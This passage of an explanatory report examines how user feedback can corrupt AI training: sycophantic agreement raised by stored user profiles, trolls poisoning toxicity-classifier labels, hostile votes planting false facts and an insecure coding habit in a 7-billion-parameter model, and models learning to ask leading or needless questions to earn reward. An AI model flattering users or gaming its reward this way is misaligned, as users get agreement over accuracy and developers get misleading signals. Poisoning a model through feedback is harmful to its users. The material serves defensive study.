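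In Naveed and Fain's test, the objective version was more accurate than the baseline, partly because it was instructed to hold a position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. But those instructions may also have made it less popular, so a developer who then trained on ratings could undo the improvement.

Stored text about a user can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a request raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. A memory of past comments might do the same, though they didn't test that.

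### Careless and hostile users

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested how much bad labels harm a classifier that detects toxic messages. They trained it on about 200 labelled examples, around ten from each simulated user. When all the users were "helpers" who labelled correctly, the error rate was 4 percent. When half were "trolls" who reversed 80 percent of their labels, it rose to 31 percent. Careless users, who gave random labels 80 percent of the time, raised it to 16 percent.

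The best defence against most kinds of troll judged users as well as individual labels. The researchers trained several classifiers, each on part of the data, and used them to check labels they hadn't been trained on. If a user's labels disagreed with the classifiers too often, the system discarded everything from that user. It then removed suspicious labels from the remaining users. This cut the error rate from 31 to 12 percent, compared with 19 percent when the system judged each label separately. Removing exactly the wrong labels would have cut it to 8 percent.

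Judging users works because it combines evidence from several labels. Suppose the classifiers disagree with 10 percent of a helper's labels and 70 percent of a troll's. One disagreement is weak evidence, but over ten labels, 95 percent of trolls and only 0.2 percent of helpers would have at least five disagreements. Going by Google's logs, however, real users seldom give ten labels.

No method helped against "gaslight" trolls, who contributed only toxic messages that were hard to recognise and labelled them all safe. Ordinary training had an error rate of 21 percent, and most of the defences raised it, to as much as 38 percent. The classifiers had no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so they couldn't identify the false labels.

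Ju and colleagues also examined messages that the public had sent to BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers rated 31 percent of them poor, and 42 percent of the poor ones rude or inappropriate. Considering a user's other messages again made the poor ones easier to find. The test used messages, not feedback labels, so it doesn't show how often real users vote dishonestly.

### False content planted by votes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a hostile user who can only chat and vote could in principle teach a shared model a specific falsehood by approving answers that contain it. They simulated the votes and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. When a tenth of the 2,000 training examples were hostile, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65 percent of multiple-choice tests, compared with 5 percent before. Its general knowledge score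 barely changed, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

In tests with false financial news, the success of hostile votes depended mainly on the number of hostile examples and much less on their share. The model chose the false news 73 percent of the time even when honest examples outnumbered hostile ones by 100 to one, compared with 34 percent when there were no hostile examples.

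The results were much weaker when the model answered in its own words. False facts appeared only after far more hostile feedback, reaching 16 percent of answers when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were hostile. An insecure coding habit was easier to plant and appeared in 60 percent of open-ended solutions. With another common training method, false facts reached only about 11 percent on multiple-choice questions and 5 percent on open ones, although the researchers call these effects comparable. They couldn't test the filters that commercial developers may use.

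### What a user can put into each channel

A thumbs up carries at most one bit, but the developer trains on the whole conversation attached to it, which the user has influenced. Restricting feedback to such a small label therefore gives little protection against hostile users, as Hillel and colleagues showed in an experiment.

Users can write false claims directly in comments, as well as instructions that a poorly designed system might follow. But comments can also show developers why users liked an answer. A thumbs up on a supportive answer looks the same whether the user was grateful for good advice or for flattery, while a developer can easily tell "you're the only one who believes in me" from "that fixed the query". This is a sensible reason to collect comments, but none of these studies measured whether reviewers find more problems by reading comments than by reading the conversations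 behind the labels.

When the system asks a yes/no question, the user supplies only the answer. A hostile user can pick the wrong option but can't add a new one, which should limit the damage. Neither Ju et al. nor Hillel et al. tested questions asked by the system, so their results don't show whether it does.

The wording of a question can influence the answer. In the earlier example, the assistant gives the order date a 40 percent chance of being what the manager meant by "March". If it asks "Did you mean the order date?" and users always answer correctly, a yes makes the order date certain. If a fifth of the users who meant another date also say yes, perhaps because the assistant seems confident, a yes raises the probability only to 77 percent. "Which date did you mean?" doesn't suggest an answer, but it isn't a yes/no question.

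Training could make leading questions more common. If a developer treated every yes as a success, a model could earn reward by asking questions that people readily agree to, such as "Is this list what you needed?" No experiment described here tested this, but Composer's unnecessary questions show that a model can learn to ask questions because asking increases its reward.
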